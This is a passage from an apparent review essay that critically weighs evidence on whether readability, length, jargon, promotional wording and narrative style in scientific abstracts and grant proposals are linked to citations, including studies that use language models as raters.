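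The size of the result also depends on which papers are compared. Hu and colleagues compared 10,000 highly cited papers with 10,000 uncited ones and found that the abstracts of the highly cited papers had longer sentences, more difficult and specialised terms, and more adjectives and adverbs. Uncited papers probably differ from highly cited ones in nearly everything, including the journal, the size of the team and the authors' command of English. Comparing these two extremes enlarges any difference in wording, and it doesn't show whether simpler sentences would raise a paper's citations from 10 to 11.

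Guerini and colleagues also compared extremes, using about 3,000 physics and astronomy papers with at least 350 citations each and a similar number with no citations. The average Flesch scores were 15.8 and 14.8, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If readability, as the formulas measure it, were strongly related to citations in these fields, this comparison should have shown it.

The same researchers did find differences in downloads and bookmarks. The most downloaded papers had much easier abstracts, with an average Flesch score of 25.9, while the papers bookmarked most often on the website CiteULike averaged 8.8. Guerini and colleagues suggest that easy abstracts attract attention at first, that people save difficult papers to study later, and that the decision to cite depends on other things. This would fit the idea that wording matters most in the early steps between seeing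 a title and citing the paper. But the two groups contain different papers, and some topics in astronomy are both easier to describe and more often downloaded.

A very large sample can make a trivial difference look important. Lu and colleagues divided their papers into the top 1 per cent by normalised citations, the next 9 per cent and the rest. In biology, the top group had slightly longer sentences and more clauses per sentence, and many of the differences were statistically significant. But the groups differed by at most 0.05 clauses per sentence, or one extra clause in every twenty sentences, which no reader would notice. In psychology, where they had only 1,797 papers, none of the differences was significant.

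### Longer abstracts

Abstract length is linked to citations more consistently than readability is. In Sienkiewicz and Altmann's data, longer abstracts went with more citations for typical papers in 97 per cent of journals, and for the most cited papers in 83 per cent. Didegah and Thelwall found correlations of 0.12 to 0.15 between abstract length and citations in their three fields, roughly twice the correlation they found for readability in biology.

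Weinberger, Evans and Allesina (2015), in *Ten Simple (Empirical) Rules for Writing Science*, tested common writing advice on more than a million abstracts from eight disciplines, published over 17 years. They compared each abstract with others in the same journal and controlled for the paper's age, number of authors and number of references. Abstracts with fewer words or fewer sentences consistently had fewer citations. Abstracts with shorter sentences had more citations only in mathematics and physics.

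Across the 15 features and eight disciplines tested, the largest drop in citations was in geology, where an abstract one standard deviation shorter than its journal's average went with 7.2 per cent fewer citations. That is about two fewer citations for a paper that would otherwise have 25, and most of the links were smaller.

Weinberger and colleagues suspect that search engines are responsible. Scientists may prefer to read short abstracts, but they can only cite papers they find, and a longer abstract contains more words that might match a search. For instance, a reader who searches for "text message reminders deprivation" may miss the trial from the first section unless its abstract mentions that one clinic served a deprived area. The explanation is plausible, but Weinberger and colleagues leave it to later studies to test whether longer abstracts are easier to find and whether that leads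 to citations.

Their results for keywords fit the search explanation less well. In every discipline, papers had fewer citations when their own keywords made up a larger share of the words in the abstract. If citations depended only on matching searches, one might expect the opposite, although a high share of keywords may mean that the abstract covers less. Sohrabi and Iraj found the reverse in education, where papers that repeated their keywords more often, relative to the length of the abstract, had more citations.

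Abstract length can also reflect the substance of the paper. A trial with six outcomes needs a longer abstract than a trial with one, and it gives later researchers more to cite. Some very short abstracts belong to minor items, such as comments and corrections, that a database has listed as articles. Kousha and Thelwall suggest in their 2022 review that these items could account for some of the link between longer abstracts and more citations. They could also help explain an extreme result from the *Lancet*, where Kostoff found that the abstracts of highly cited papers from 1997 to 1999 had 2.5 to 7 times as many words as those of poorly cited ones.

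Letchford and colleagues' result in favour of short abstracts, like much of their result for titles, probably comes from differences between journals. The pattern appeared when they compared whole journals, and they point out that some leading journals strictly limit abstract length, such as to 125 words at *Science*. The result seems less likely to come from their choice of sample, the 30,000 most cited papers from each year (300,000 in total), because Sienkiewicz and Altmann found that in most journals, even among the most cited papers, those with longer abstracts were cited more.

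Abstract length also confounds measures of complexity. Longer abstracts often include details such as the statistical model, drug names and the limits of the sample, which add long words and lower the Flesch score. If a paper gets more citations because its abstract is more informative, a study that doesn't control for length will wrongly attribute them to difficult prose.

Sienkiewicz and Altmann found opposite results with two measures of vocabulary, using the same abstracts and citation counts. Herdan's C compares the number of different words in a text with its total length, and it tends to fall as a text gets longer because writers start to repeat words. On this measure, varied vocabulary went with fewer citations in most journals. The z-index corrects for length, and on that measure varied vocabulary went with more citations in 82 per cent of journals.

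Culbert, Kenett and Mayr (2025), in *Originality in scientific titles and abstracts can predict citation count*, measured variety in another way. They used a language model to represent each sentence's meaning as a list of numbers, then calculated the average distance between sentences. Papers with a wider spread had more citations after five years in every field. The adjusted R² was 0.13, so the statistical model accounted for about 13 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of citations. This is a stronger link than any formula in the table has plausibly shown for individual papers. But the measure reflects subject matter as well as style. An abstract that moves from a gene to mice to a trial in patients will have a wide spread because the study covered all three.

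### Technical vocabulary

Weinberger and colleagues also counted how many words in each abstract appeared in a standard English dictionary and how many appeared on a list of easy words. Abstracts with fewer of either were cited more, which, taken at face value, suggests that jargon helps.

Rangarajan and Krishnan cite Martínez and Mammola's 2021 paper, "Specialized terminology reduces the number of citations of scientific papers", as evidence from biology, and they expect the same effect in machine learning. That paper and the larger study may have counted different kinds of word, which could explain why they seem to contradict each other. For example, "heterogeneity" is unlikely to be on a list of easy words, but scientists in almost every field know it, whereas most biologists don't know "troglobiont", an animal that lives only in caves.

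General scientific vocabulary makes a text formal without shutting out many of the people who might cite it, whereas narrow terminology can lead most of them to think the paper is not for them, much as a Latin species name in a title might. So general vocabulary may go with more citations and narrow terminology with fewer. A study would have to count the two separately in the same abstracts to find out. Even then, as with species names, a lower citation count might be due to the subject rather than the wording, because papers full of narrow terms are often about narrow subjects.

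### Ratings from language models

Since the formulas miss so much, some researchers have asked language models to judge the text instead. In an early example from April 2023, de Winter gave ChatGPT-4 the abstracts of 2,222 articles published in *PLOS ONE* in January and February 2022. He asked it to rate each abstract from 0 to 100 on 30 words or phrases, such as "engaging", "rigorous" and "accessible", and on their 30 opposites. He collected the citation counts in January 2024, when the articles were about two years old.

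Many of the 60 ratings rose and fell together, so de Winter used principal component analysis to combine them into three broader scores: "Quality and Reliability", "Accessibility and Understandability" and "Novelty and Engagement". Papers with higher accessibility scores had more citations and more readers on the reference manager Mendeley. Novelty scores were also linked to citations, but quality scores had almost no link. ChatGPT's ratings predicted citations better than the traditional readability formulas.

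The ratings for a single abstract were unreliable. When de Winter repeated the exercise with the descriptions in a different order, the average ratings across all abstracts barely changed, but the correlation between two ratings of the same abstract averaged only 0.27. Ratings for "easy to understand" were the most consistent, with a correlation of 0.57. He averaged four runs to reduce the noise. Such random errors usually weaken a correlation, so they are unlikely to have produced the link with citations.

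A more serious problem is that the accessibility score depends on the subject as well as the writing. Abstracts that ChatGPT rated as "technical" had much lower accessibility scores. *PLOS ONE* publishes research from many fields, and a survey of sleep habits will seem more accessible than a study of protein folding, however well the protein study is written. If papers on everyday subjects attracted more citations in those two years (and early 2022 was still a busy time for research on COVID-19), the score would predict citations even if style had no effect.

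Rangarajan and Krishnan also had language models rate NeurIPS abstracts from 1 to 5 for ease of reading, using six openly available models and three sets of instructions. In all 18 combinations of model and instructions, the top tenth of papers by citations scored as easier than the bottom tenth, by between 0.11 and 0.48 points. Judging by the margins of error, the typical gap was about half a standard deviation, roughly twice the gap in sentence length. So the models' ratings separated highly cited papers from rarely cited ones better than the formulas did, as in de Winter's study.

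However, the models may rate a famous paper's abstract as easy to read because their training data included other explanations of the same idea. A famous NeurIPS paper appears in many tutorials, blog posts and later papers, any of which could be in that data. De Winter guarded against this by choosing papers that came out after ChatGPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, but the papers Rangarajan and Krishnan studied go back to 1987.

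## Do positive and promotional words bring more citations?

Promotional language, or hype, means words that authors use to praise their work or stress its importance or novelty, such as "unprecedented". In two large studies, one or two such words in the abstract were associated with about 9 per cent more citations. The direction of this link is more consistent than that of the link between readability and citations. It is harder to tell whether the words attracted the citations or whether authors used them for findings that would have been cited more anyway.

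### Counting words of praise

The simplest way to measure positive language is to count words from a fixed list. In *Use of positive and negative words in scientific PubMed abstracts*, Vinkers, Tijdink and Otte (2015) searched PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for 25 positive words, such as "robust" and "promising". About 2 per cent of records from 1974 to 1980 had at least one of the words in the title or abstract, and by 2014 the share was 17.5 per cent.

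Neil Millar and his colleagues compiled a longer list of 139 adjectives for *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts* (2022), which covers grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). At least one of these adjectives appeared in 97 per cent of the NIH abstracts from 2020. In *Increasing Use of Promotional Language in Orthopaedic Surgery Abstracts* (2024), Halvorson, Wong and Feeley found at least one in 92.5 per cent of abstracts from the same year.

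A list that flags nearly every abstract must contain many ordinary words. According to PLOS Blogs' *Bad and Good(-ish) News on the Abstract Spin Cycle*, the 139 adjectives include "systematic" and "reproducible", and one of the 25 positive words, "supportive", is neutral in "supportive care".

The same word can describe or praise, as in "Our novel analysis covers 300 patients infected with the novel coronavirus." The first "novel" praises the analysis and could be cut without losing information, while the second identifies the virus.

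*Hype or not?* (Batalo, Shimomoto and Millar, 2025) gives guidelines for deciding whether an adjective is hype. An annotator first checks whether the adjective makes a positive judgement. For example, "first" does not in "the first week of treatment". A positive adjective counts as hype if it is exaggerated ("revolutionary"), if the sentence would lose almost nothing without it, if another word strengthens it ("truly novel"), or if it stands beside another adjective of the same kind. In unclear cases, the annotator considers whether the rest of the sentence is promotional.

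Three researchers applied these guidelines to 550 sentences from NIH grant abstracts, 50 for each of 11 adjectives about novelty. They disagreed about 119 sentences at first and settled all but 13 by discussion. They judged "unprecedented" to be hype every time, "innovative" in 41 of 50 sentences and "novel" in only 18 of 49. By their judgments, counting every "novel" as hype would misclassify nearly two thirds of those sentences.

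Some of the guidelines' classifications are debatable. They class "discovered a novel gene" as hype because a newly discovered gene is new by definition, though many biologists would see nothing boastful in the phrase. They also class "revolutionary" as hype even when it is true, and Batalo and colleagues concede that penicillin was revolutionary. Neither a word list nor guidelines like these can show whether a paper's promotional adjectives are justified. A third method, which compares an abstract with rewritten versions of the same content, is meant to come closer to measuring this.

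### Abstracts in *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS*

In *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations*, Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) applied the list of 139 words to 136,615 abstracts published in *Nature*, *Science* and *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (*PNAS*) between 1991 and 2023. They collected the citation counts in June 2023.

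The average abstract had 180 words, of which 1.5 were on the list. Each extra percentage point of promotional words, or about two more words in an abstract of that length, was associated with 14 per cent more citations a year. This fell to 9 per cent after the researchers controlled for the journal, publication year, length of the abstract, number of authors, spread of institutions, general positivity of the text and broad field. Papers in these journals averaged 15 citations a year, so 9 per cent is between one and two extra citations a year.

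Stavrova and colleagues calculate that two extra promotional words amount to 33.6 more citations over 16 years, but they used the 14 per cent estimate made without the controls. At 9 per cent, the gain would be 21.6 citations on top of an average of 240. A typical paper has fewer citations than the average and would gain less. Promotional words also predict any one paper's citations poorly. Without the controls, they accounted for only about 1.5 per cent of the variation, by the researchers' reported measure of fit.

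The control for field is coarse. The researchers sorted the abstracts into 20 fields but merged these into three groups, and the formal and natural sciences group contains 105,177 of the papers. Differences in wording and citation habits between fields in the same group, such as molecular biology and geology, could therefore account for some of the link.

Some words on the list also have technical meanings, such as "stellar" in astronomy. To check whether this mattered, the researchers repeated the analysis without the abstracts with exceptionally high scores and got similar results. However, the cut-off was about six listed words in a 180-word abstract, so an astronomy abstract that mentions "stellar" twice would have stayed in.

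The link with citations has weakened over time. In the version with controls, the multiplier for an extra percentage point shrank by about 0.4 per cent with each later publication year. If the gain was 9 per cent in 2007, the average year of publication, a steady decline at this rate would mean a gain of about 16 per cent for papers from 1991 and about 2 per cent for those from 2023. Readers may have got used to the words, or "novel" may have been a better sign of an original paper when fewer authors used it. Over the same period, the link between promotional language and mentions on social media grew stronger.

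### Positive words in medicine

*Gender differences in how scientists present the importance of their research* (Lerchenmueller, Sorenson and Jena, 2019) covers 101,720 clinical research articles published from 2002 to 2017. About 12 per cent had at least one of the 25 positive words the study looked for in their title or abstract.

Articles with a positive word had 9.4 per cent more citations than those without, after adjusting for the journal, the year, the number of authors and how often papers on similar topics use positive words. The last adjustment is sensible because a fashionable topic could lead to both more positive words and more citations. The difference was 13.0 per cent in the 24 journals with an impact factor above 10. In the other clinical journals, it was 3.3 per cent and could have been due to chance.

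Nearly half of the articles with a positive word used "novel". If most of those uses were descriptive, as they were in Batalo and colleagues' small sample of grant abstracts, part of the 9.4 per cent may arise because papers about new drugs or newly found genes get more citations than papers about familiar ones.

Lerchenmueller and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether men praise their work more than women do. When both the first and last authors were women, 10.9 per cent of articles used a positive word, compared with 12.2 per cent of other articles. The gap was wider in journals with high impact factors (10.7 per cent against 12.9 per cent), but it almost vanished in a broader set of 6.2 million life science articles. They suggest that differences in self-promotion may contribute to career gaps between men and women, including a gap in citations.

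Differences in the use of positive words must contribute very little to the citation gap between women and men. Even if a positive word caused 9.4 per cent more citations, a difference of 1.3 percentage points in how often authors use one would change average citations by only about 0.1 per cent. In Stavrova and colleagues' data, papers with a woman as first author had 19 per cent fewer citations a year than those with a man as first author.

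Women may also gain less than men from praising their work more. Stavrova and colleagues used 24 models to test whether the benefits of promotional language depended on the gender of the first or last author. The benefit was smaller for women in ten of them, including those for citations with all the controls. The other 14 showed no clear difference, and none showed women's papers doing worse when they used more promotional words.

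### Thirty rewrites of the same abstract

A paper may use bold words because its results are strong or because its authors like bold words, and counting the words cannot separate these two causes. In *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, Qiu, Chen and Li (2025) tried to separate them by comparing each paper's abstract with others that a language model had written about the same results. They sampled 8,485 papers submitted between 2017 and 2025 to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference.

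They first used a language model to extract each paper's methods, experiments and results, leaving out the narrative around them. A model then used this material to write 30 abstracts, each in the style of a different persona and within 15 words of the original abstract's length. One persona was a mid-career academic, scarred by harsh reviews, who stressed every limitation. Another imitated the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and was instructed to be optimistic and highlight benefits to society.

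The next step was to place the personas on a scale. The researchers showed GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, two personas' abstracts for the same paper and asked which one overclaimed more. They did this for 20 papers with each of the 435 possible pairs of personas, or 8,700 comparisons. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which can also rank chess players from the results of their games. It gives each persona a strength π, such that

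P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

The style score is the natural logarithm of π. An abstract should therefore win about 73 per cent of comparisons with one that scores one point lower, and about 88 per cent with one that scores two points lower.

Finally, GPT-4o compared each original abstract with its own 30 rewrites. Originals that sounded bolder than nearly all of their rewrites scored high, and those that sounded more modest than even the cautious academic's version scored low. The scores ranged from −4.7 to 4.5. To check these comparisons, the researchers gave 69 of them to 42 people with computer science degrees, and the majority agreed with GPT-4o 88 per cent of the time.

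Each extra point of style score was associated with about 25 more citations (uncertainty range 12 to 37) and about three more online posts about the paper. These figures are adjusted for publication year, subfield and the conference reviewers' average score.

The style score had almost no correlation with the reviewers' ratings (−0.015), and reviewers did not disagree more about papers with bold abstracts. Qiu and colleagues explain the contrast by saying that reviewers have the whole paper and must judge its novelty and soundness, whereas many other readers see only the abstract. This is plausible, but citations also depend on things that reviewers do not score, and some of these may be more common in papers with a bold style.

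Controlling for review scores probably changes the estimate little, because papers with bold abstracts had no higher ratings. The control is meant to separate the effect of bold wording from the tendency of papers that reviewers admired to collect more citations. The lack of correlation between bold wording and ratings also counts against the simplest rival explanation, that bold abstracts belong to papers that experts consider better.

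The control does not account for influences on citations that do not affect review scores, such as the laboratory's fame, free software that comes with the paper or a sudden rise in the topic's popularity.

The rewrites also leave out some of the substance, because the personas worked only from the methods and results. For example, the rewrites may not mention that a paper was the first to solve a well-known problem. If the original abstract truthfully mentioned this, it would probably beat the rewrites and get a higher style score, even though the difference came from a fact about the research.

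Qiu and colleagues used raw citation counts, which a few famous papers can inflate, so their figure of 25 citations is hard to convert into a percentage. They compare it with the 89 extra citations associated with each extra point from reviewers, but points on the two scales are not equivalent.

They also tried a simpler measure, asking a language model to rate from 1 to 10 how much each abstract overclaimed relative to the methods and results. Each extra point was associated with about 26 fewer citations, although this estimate is much less certain. The two measures may capture different things. The simpler one may pick out more abstracts that exaggerate weak results rather than make the most of strong ones.

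Average style scores at ICLR rose sharply after 2023, and AI writing tools probably explain much of the rise. Among papers from 2024 and 2025, the researchers estimate that language models wrote about 21 per cent of the text in the boldest tenth of abstracts, compared with 9 per cent in the most modest tenth. Two thirds of the personas also wrote more boldly than the human authors, although they were instructed not to be too promotional. An AI system that writes papers may therefore produce promotional abstracts even if it isn't rewarded for them.

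### Grant proposals

Promotional words might matter more in a grant proposal than in a paper, because the funder decides before there are any results. Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science*, counted uses of 139 promotional words in 13,520 proposals submitted to the Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark from 2015 to 2022. They controlled for the applicant's earlier publications, citations and grants, among other things.

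Each extra percentage point of promotional words was associated with 46 per cent higher odds of funding. A proposal with the median share of promotional words, 1 per cent, had an estimated 14.8 per cent chance of funding, and at 2 per cent the chance would be about 20 per cent. In a proposal of average length, that extra point is about 29 words. Peng and colleagues found a similar pattern in 3,210 proposals from one American university to the NIH and the National Science Foundation.

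They also scored the Danish proposals for innovativeness, giving higher scores to those that cited combinations of earlier work that rarely appear together. Each extra percentage point of promotional words was associated with a score 1.4 points higher, compared with a median of about 8. The score predicts how original a project is but doesn't directly measure its citations. Nobody checked whether the ideas worked. Proposals with higher scores were no more likely to win funding.

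Peng and colleagues used the impact factors of the journals that published the resulting papers instead of counting citations, because many of the papers were too recent. Proposals with 2 per cent promotional words led to papers in journals with an average impact factor of 8.6, compared with 6.9 for proposals with 1 per cent. Citations vary so much within a journal that its impact factor is only a rough guide to how often researchers cite a particular paper.

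The link with journals is still informative because the editors and referees who accept a paper rarely see the grant proposal. The proposal's adjectives could influence their decisions only indirectly, for example by winning the project more money, but the comparison controlled for grant size. More likely, scientists with ambitious projects describe them in stronger terms, or scientists who promote their proposals also promote their papers.

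In a separate test, Peng and colleagues replaced the promotional words in proposals with neutral synonyms and used a language model to measure how positive the text sounded. The proposals nearly always became less positive, as expected when a "revolutionary innovation" becomes a "different innovation". The test cannot show whether a funder would have made a different decision. Even if funding had changed, tone alone would not explain it, because the two phrases also make different claims about the work.

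### When the praise is deserved

The main alternative explanation for all these results is that authors praise their work more when the work deserves it. Vinkers and colleagues acknowledge that better science could partly explain even the long-term rise in positive words, though they think exaggeration is more likely.

A modest tendency of this kind would be enough to produce a 9 per cent difference in citations. Suppose that major advances average 20 citations and other papers average 10, whatever words they use. If major advances make up 20 per cent of papers with promotional abstracts and 10 per cent of papers without them, the two groups will average 12 and 11 citations. The papers with promotional abstracts would then have 9 per cent more citations, even though the wording had no effect.

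The difference between journals fits this explanation. Vinkers and colleagues found fewer positive words in journals with high impact factors and suggest that stricter editing may be the reason. If editors there remove undeserved praise, the remaining praise will be a better sign of an important result, and its link with citations should be stronger, as Lerchenmueller and colleagues found. The link could also be stronger because the leading journals have more readers from outside a paper's specialty, who may depend more on the abstract to judge what matters.

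Simple comparisons could also underestimate how much promotional words help. Authors with dull results may add such words to compensate, which would make promotional papers weaker on average than they sound. ICLR papers that a language model rated as overclaiming received fewer citations, which is weak evidence of this.

The 9 per cent estimate of what the words themselves add is more likely too high than too low. In the *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS* data, the link with citations shrank by about a third once the researchers controlled for basic differences between papers, and they had no measure of how important each finding was. The ICLR study had something closer to such a measure, and its result is the best evidence in this group that style itself has some effect. A firmer answer would need an experiment that adds or removes the praise at random, as a trial with cancer clinicians did.

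## Are papers that tell a clear story cited more?

Writing guides often advise scientists to tell a story. In climate science, marketing and the social sciences, researchers have found that papers with clearer or more story-like writing get more citations. Most of the links are small, and they are hard to interpret because one clean result is easier to tell as a story than five messy ones.

There is no standard way to measure how much of a story a paper tells. *Narrative Style Influences Citation Frequency in Climate Change Science* (Hillier, Kelly and Klinger, 2016) asked people to look for six elements of narrative in abstracts. *The Evolution of Narrativity in Abstracts of the Biomedical Literature* (2023) used software that scores a text against preset lists of words.

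In writing guides, "story" often has a different meaning, a problem and its resolution. *Title, abstract and keywords*, a guide to writing papers, recommends setting the scene and then introducing a conflict, such as a gap in knowledge. It adds that indicators of narrative correlate with citation rates. But Hillier and colleagues did not examine whether abstracts stated or resolved a problem, so their results cannot support the advice to introduce a conflict.

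### Climate science abstracts

Hillier and colleagues collected abstracts from the 19 journals that published the most papers on climate change in 2009 and 2010. They analysed 732 abstracts from papers with a median of 69 citations by March 2016. Seven paid online workers from English-speaking countries answered six questions about each abstract. For the three elements that involved counting, the researchers divided the average count by the abstract's length.

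| Element | What the workers recorded | Link with citations |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Whether the abstract mentions a specific place or time | None detected |
| Narrator | Whether the writer appears in the text, as in "we" or "our" | None detected |
| Sensory language | Number of sensory or emotional words | Correlation of 0.14 |
| Conjunctions | Number of words that mark cause, contrast or order in time | Correlation of 0.21 |
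| Connectivity | Number of explicit links to the sentence before | Correlation of 0.17 |
| Appeal | Whether the abstract appeals to the reader or recommends action | More citations |

A correlation of 0.21 means that in about 57 of 100 random pairs of papers, the paper with more conjunctions in its abstract also has more citations. If conjunctions do help a paper get cited, removing them to split sentences and improve a readability score could reduce its citations.

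The researchers also combined the six elements into one index of narrativity. It accounted for 5 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of citations, while the journal accounted for 43 per cent. The two overlap heavily, because abstracts in journals with higher impact factors were much more narrative. Across the 19 journals, impact factor accounted for 62 per cent of the variation in each journal's average index. Hillier and colleagues suggest that papers in *Nature* and *Science* may need a more narrative style to reach readers from many disciplines, or that senior authors, who publish there more often, may feel freer to write that way.

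Narrativity explains little of the variation in citations beyond what the journal's impact factor explains. Impact factor alone accounted for 37 per cent of the variation. Adding the narrativity index, the publication year and the number of authors raised this to only 41 per cent, and some of those four points must come from the other two variables. Hillier and colleagues' advice that authors can increase their visibility by writing more narratively is therefore stronger than their data justify.

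Part of the remaining link between storytelling and citations may come from what the papers are about. An abstract about dying coral reefs will contain more emotional words than one about calibrating a satellite. Similarly, authors can only recommend action if they have found something that calls for it.

### Concrete, plain and active writing

*Marketing Ideas* (Warren, Farmer and colleagues, 2021) examines clarity rather than storytelling. It attributes unclear writing to abstraction, technical language and passive writing that hides who did what. Readability formulas don't measure any of these directly.

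They analysed 1,640 articles published from 2000 to 2010 in three leading marketing journals. They measured concreteness with 4,000 people's ratings of individual words on a scale from 1 to 5, on which "logo" scores 4.41 and "equality" 1.41. They also counted phrases such as "for example" on each page, calculated how common each article's words are on the web, and measured the share of sentences without the passive voice.

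Articles that scored one standard deviation above average on any of the four measures had 8 to 14 per cent more Google Scholar citations. For active voice, that means using it in 95 per cent of sentences instead of the average 88 per cent. These figures are adjusted for the journal, topic, research method, rank of the authors' university and many other factors. Articles with easier Flesch Reading Ease scores had slightly fewer citations.

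Together, the four coefficients imply that an article one standard deviation above average on every measure would have about 50 per cent more citations. Warren and colleagues estimate the gain at 157 Google Scholar citations for an article in the *Journal of Marketing*. Very few articles are that clear, though. If the four measures varied independently, only about one of the 1,640 articles would score that high on all four.

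The measure of technical language is also doubtful. Warren and colleagues gave "the" a score of 1, scored every other word by how often it appears relative to "the", and averaged the scores across the article. Only a few other words, such as "of" and "and", score anywhere near 1, so an extra "the" raises the average far more than replacing "endogeneity" with an everyday noun. This measure had the strongest link with Google Scholar citations, but it probably depends more on small grammatical words than on jargon.

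Warren and colleagues tested whether scholars understood the clearer articles better by asking 266 marketing academics to read the opening of one of nine published articles. The nine were those with the highest, lowest and most average clarity scores in each of three subfields. Readers said they understood 82 per cent of the clear openings, 74 per cent of the average ones and 69 per cent of the unclear ones. They also rated authors as more competent when the opening was clear than when it was unclear (5.5 against 4.9 out of 7), which counts against Ante's suggestion that authors can use complex writing to signal competence.

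However, the nine openings came from different articles, so the clear ones may have described easier research. Warren and colleagues partly checked for this by asking another 107 academics to rate the articles' quality and the authors' prestige from the titles, abstracts and names. The ratings hardly differed, but this doesn't rule out easier research, because a simple study can be as good as a complicated one. The readers also estimated their own understanding, which is less reliable than testing them with questions about the text.

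### Why experts write unclearly

Warren and colleagues blame unclear writing partly on the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty of imagining not knowing something. A researcher who has studied "service failures" for years may forget that readers need an example, such as a waiter spilling coffee on a customer. In a 2001 experiment they describe, students learning about an electronic circuit made three times as many mistakes when their teachers had advanced training in electronics. These teachers gave abstract instructions like "close the circuit" instead of telling students where to put the wire.

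Warren and colleagues tested the idea on researchers by asking marketing PhD students to summarise their own main project and a colleague's. The 47 students who finished rated their summaries of their own work as clearer, at 5.5 out of 7 on average against 4.9 for their summaries of colleagues' work. According to the computer measures, however, the summaries of their own work were less clear. Two other PhD students, who didn't know which summaries were which, also rated the summaries of the writers' own work as less clear (4.2 against 4.5), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

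The experiment is therefore better evidence that familiarity makes writers overconfident than that it makes their writing worse. The students also chose which colleague's project to describe, and they may have picked one with a simple, memorable finding. Warren and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment. They taught half of a group of online workers about research on social exclusion and the other half about an unrelated topic, then asked everyone to proofread a report on social exclusion. Those who had learned about social exclusion were less likely to notice sentences that would be unclear to other readers.

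### Do function words separate style from content?

Clear and unclear papers may also differ in subject, so a difference in their citations may not be due to style. In *Style, content, and the success of ideas*, Boghrati, Berger and Packard (2023) tried to solve this problem by counting only function words, such as "the", "and", "on", "we" and "not". These words appear in texts on every subject, so they treat them as a sign of how authors write rather than what they write about.

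One study used the full text of 28,774 articles published from 1990 to 2018 in leading journals in psychology, economics, political science, anthropology and sociology. The researchers first predicted each article's citations from its mix of 80 topics, its journal and year, and features such as its length and number of authors. They then added how often the article used each of nine kinds of function word. This raised the share of variation in citations that the model explained from 20.8 to 21.7 per cent. With a neural network, which can detect more complicated patterns, the share rose from 20.9 to 23.4 per cent.

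Boghrati and colleagues report that style accounts for 4 to 11 per cent of the "variance explained", which is only the part of the variation in citations that their models could explain. Function words account for about 1 to 2.5 per cent of all the variation. The researchers' figures imply that topics account for about 9 per cent, while more than three quarters remains unexplained.

The estimate also depends heavily on which other factors are in the model. When Boghrati and colleagues controlled for author prominence, function words raised the share of variation explained from 10.0 to 16.8 per cent. When they instead controlled for how many authors worked in the United States, function words added only 0.7 percentage points.

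Using only the abstract's function words did not improve the predictions. If style mattered mainly by persuading people to open a paper, it should have mattered most in the abstract.

The assumption that function words carry no content is also wrong in some important cases. Removing "not" from "The messages did not reduce missed appointments" reverses the finding. Articles with more negations had fewer citations, but papers that find no effect need more negations and may be cited less because of that result. Other function words, such as "any" and "lots", can change how strong a claim is.

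Boghrati and colleagues defend their method by noting that function words had an average correlation of only 0.05 with the topics. This does not solve the problem, because two trials on the same topic can have opposite results. The researchers acknowledge that they could not fully control for the quality or novelty of the ideas.

They also ran experiments in which online participants each read one sentence about some research. In one, 234 people read that a drug either "has" or "had" achieved a 15 per cent reduction in cancer cells. Those who read "has" rated the research more important (5.97 against 5.60 out of 7). But "had achieved" may suggest that the reduction did not last, so the two sentences may not report the same finding.

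Another experiment, with 185 people, is better evidence for an effect of style because the content was almost identical in both versions. Participants rated a more cost-efficient way to produce clean energy as more important when the sentence describing it began "We reveal" instead of "Results reveal" (6.15 against 5.76). But a member of the public rating one sentence is doing something very different from a researcher deciding which papers to cite.

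Articles with more uses of "I" and "we" in their opening sections tended to be cited more, while those with more in the methods and results tended to be cited less. Boghrati and colleagues suggest that personal language makes authors seem knowledgeable when they present an argument but makes their choice of methods seem subjective. Hillier and colleagues found no link between first-person narration and citations in climate science abstracts.

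### Do the results hold in ecology?

*On the makeup of high-impact reviews in ecology* (Veresoglou and Agathokleous, 2026) studied 333 review articles published in ten journals in 2020. It measured their style with Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), the program that Boghrati and colleagues had used to count function words. Citations were linked to two of LIWC's four summary scores for style and to the length of the article. Together, these three features accounted for 1.9 per cent of the variation in citations. More than half of that came from length, so style accounted for less than 1 per cent.

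Even the results behind this small share do not replicate those from the social sciences. Papers with higher scores for "clout", LIWC's measure of confident, high-status language, had more citations in the social sciences but fewer in ecology. Boghrati and colleagues also found more citations for papers with low scores for "analytical thinking", which indicate a more narrative style, but Veresoglou and Agathokleous found no such link.

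The two groups also interpret the same words differently. Veresoglou and Agathokleous treat prepositions and the words "the" and "a" as signs that an author is setting the scene. They expected highly cited reviews to use more of these words at the beginning and end, but found this only after excluding a journal with unusually short articles. Boghrati and colleagues treat the same words as signs of complexity, and found that papers with fewer of them in the opening sections had more citations. The counts alone cannot show which interpretation is right.

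### Is a clear story presentation or substance?

Part of a paper's clarity clearly comes from its presentation. In the text-message trial, the researchers could write "A receptionist texted 2,000 patients" instead of "Prompting was administered" without changing their methods or findings. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) had 20 experts rate extracts from papers alongside versions that a language model had improved. The experts found the improved versions clearer and more exciting. *Better Writing in Scientific Publications Builds Reader Confidence and Understanding* (Ryba, Doubleday and colleagues, 2021) tested readers on abstracts written at four levels of difficulty and found that better writing increased their confidence and understanding.

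AI reviewers can also separate clarity from the quality of the research, at least in part. *Style over Substance?* (2026) rewrote papers to vary how native-sounding the English was. Four of the six AI reviewers gave slightly higher clarity scores to the more native-sounding versions. Their scores for soundness, significance and evidence hardly changed, nor did the overall ratings.

Whether a paper has a clear story to tell depends mostly on its substance. Suppose a trial finds that text message reminders halved missed appointments at one clinic and made no difference at another, and nobody knows why. An accurate abstract would have to report both results and leave the difference unexplained. A trial with the same result at both clinics would be much easier to describe, and other researchers would probably find it easier to use and cite.

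A practical test is whether another writer could make the same improvement with the same data and without hiding anything. Active sentences, helpful examples and a sensible order pass this test, but a single clean result or a causal claim that the evidence cannot support does not. Leaving out the second clinic to simplify the story would change the results that the paper reports.

By this test, active voice, which Warren and colleagues measured, is almost entirely a matter of presentation. A recommendation for action, one of Hillier and colleagues' elements, depends largely on what the researchers found. Conjunctions and concrete words depend on both. A writer can add them to almost any text, but more easily when the study has identified a cause or observed something people can picture.

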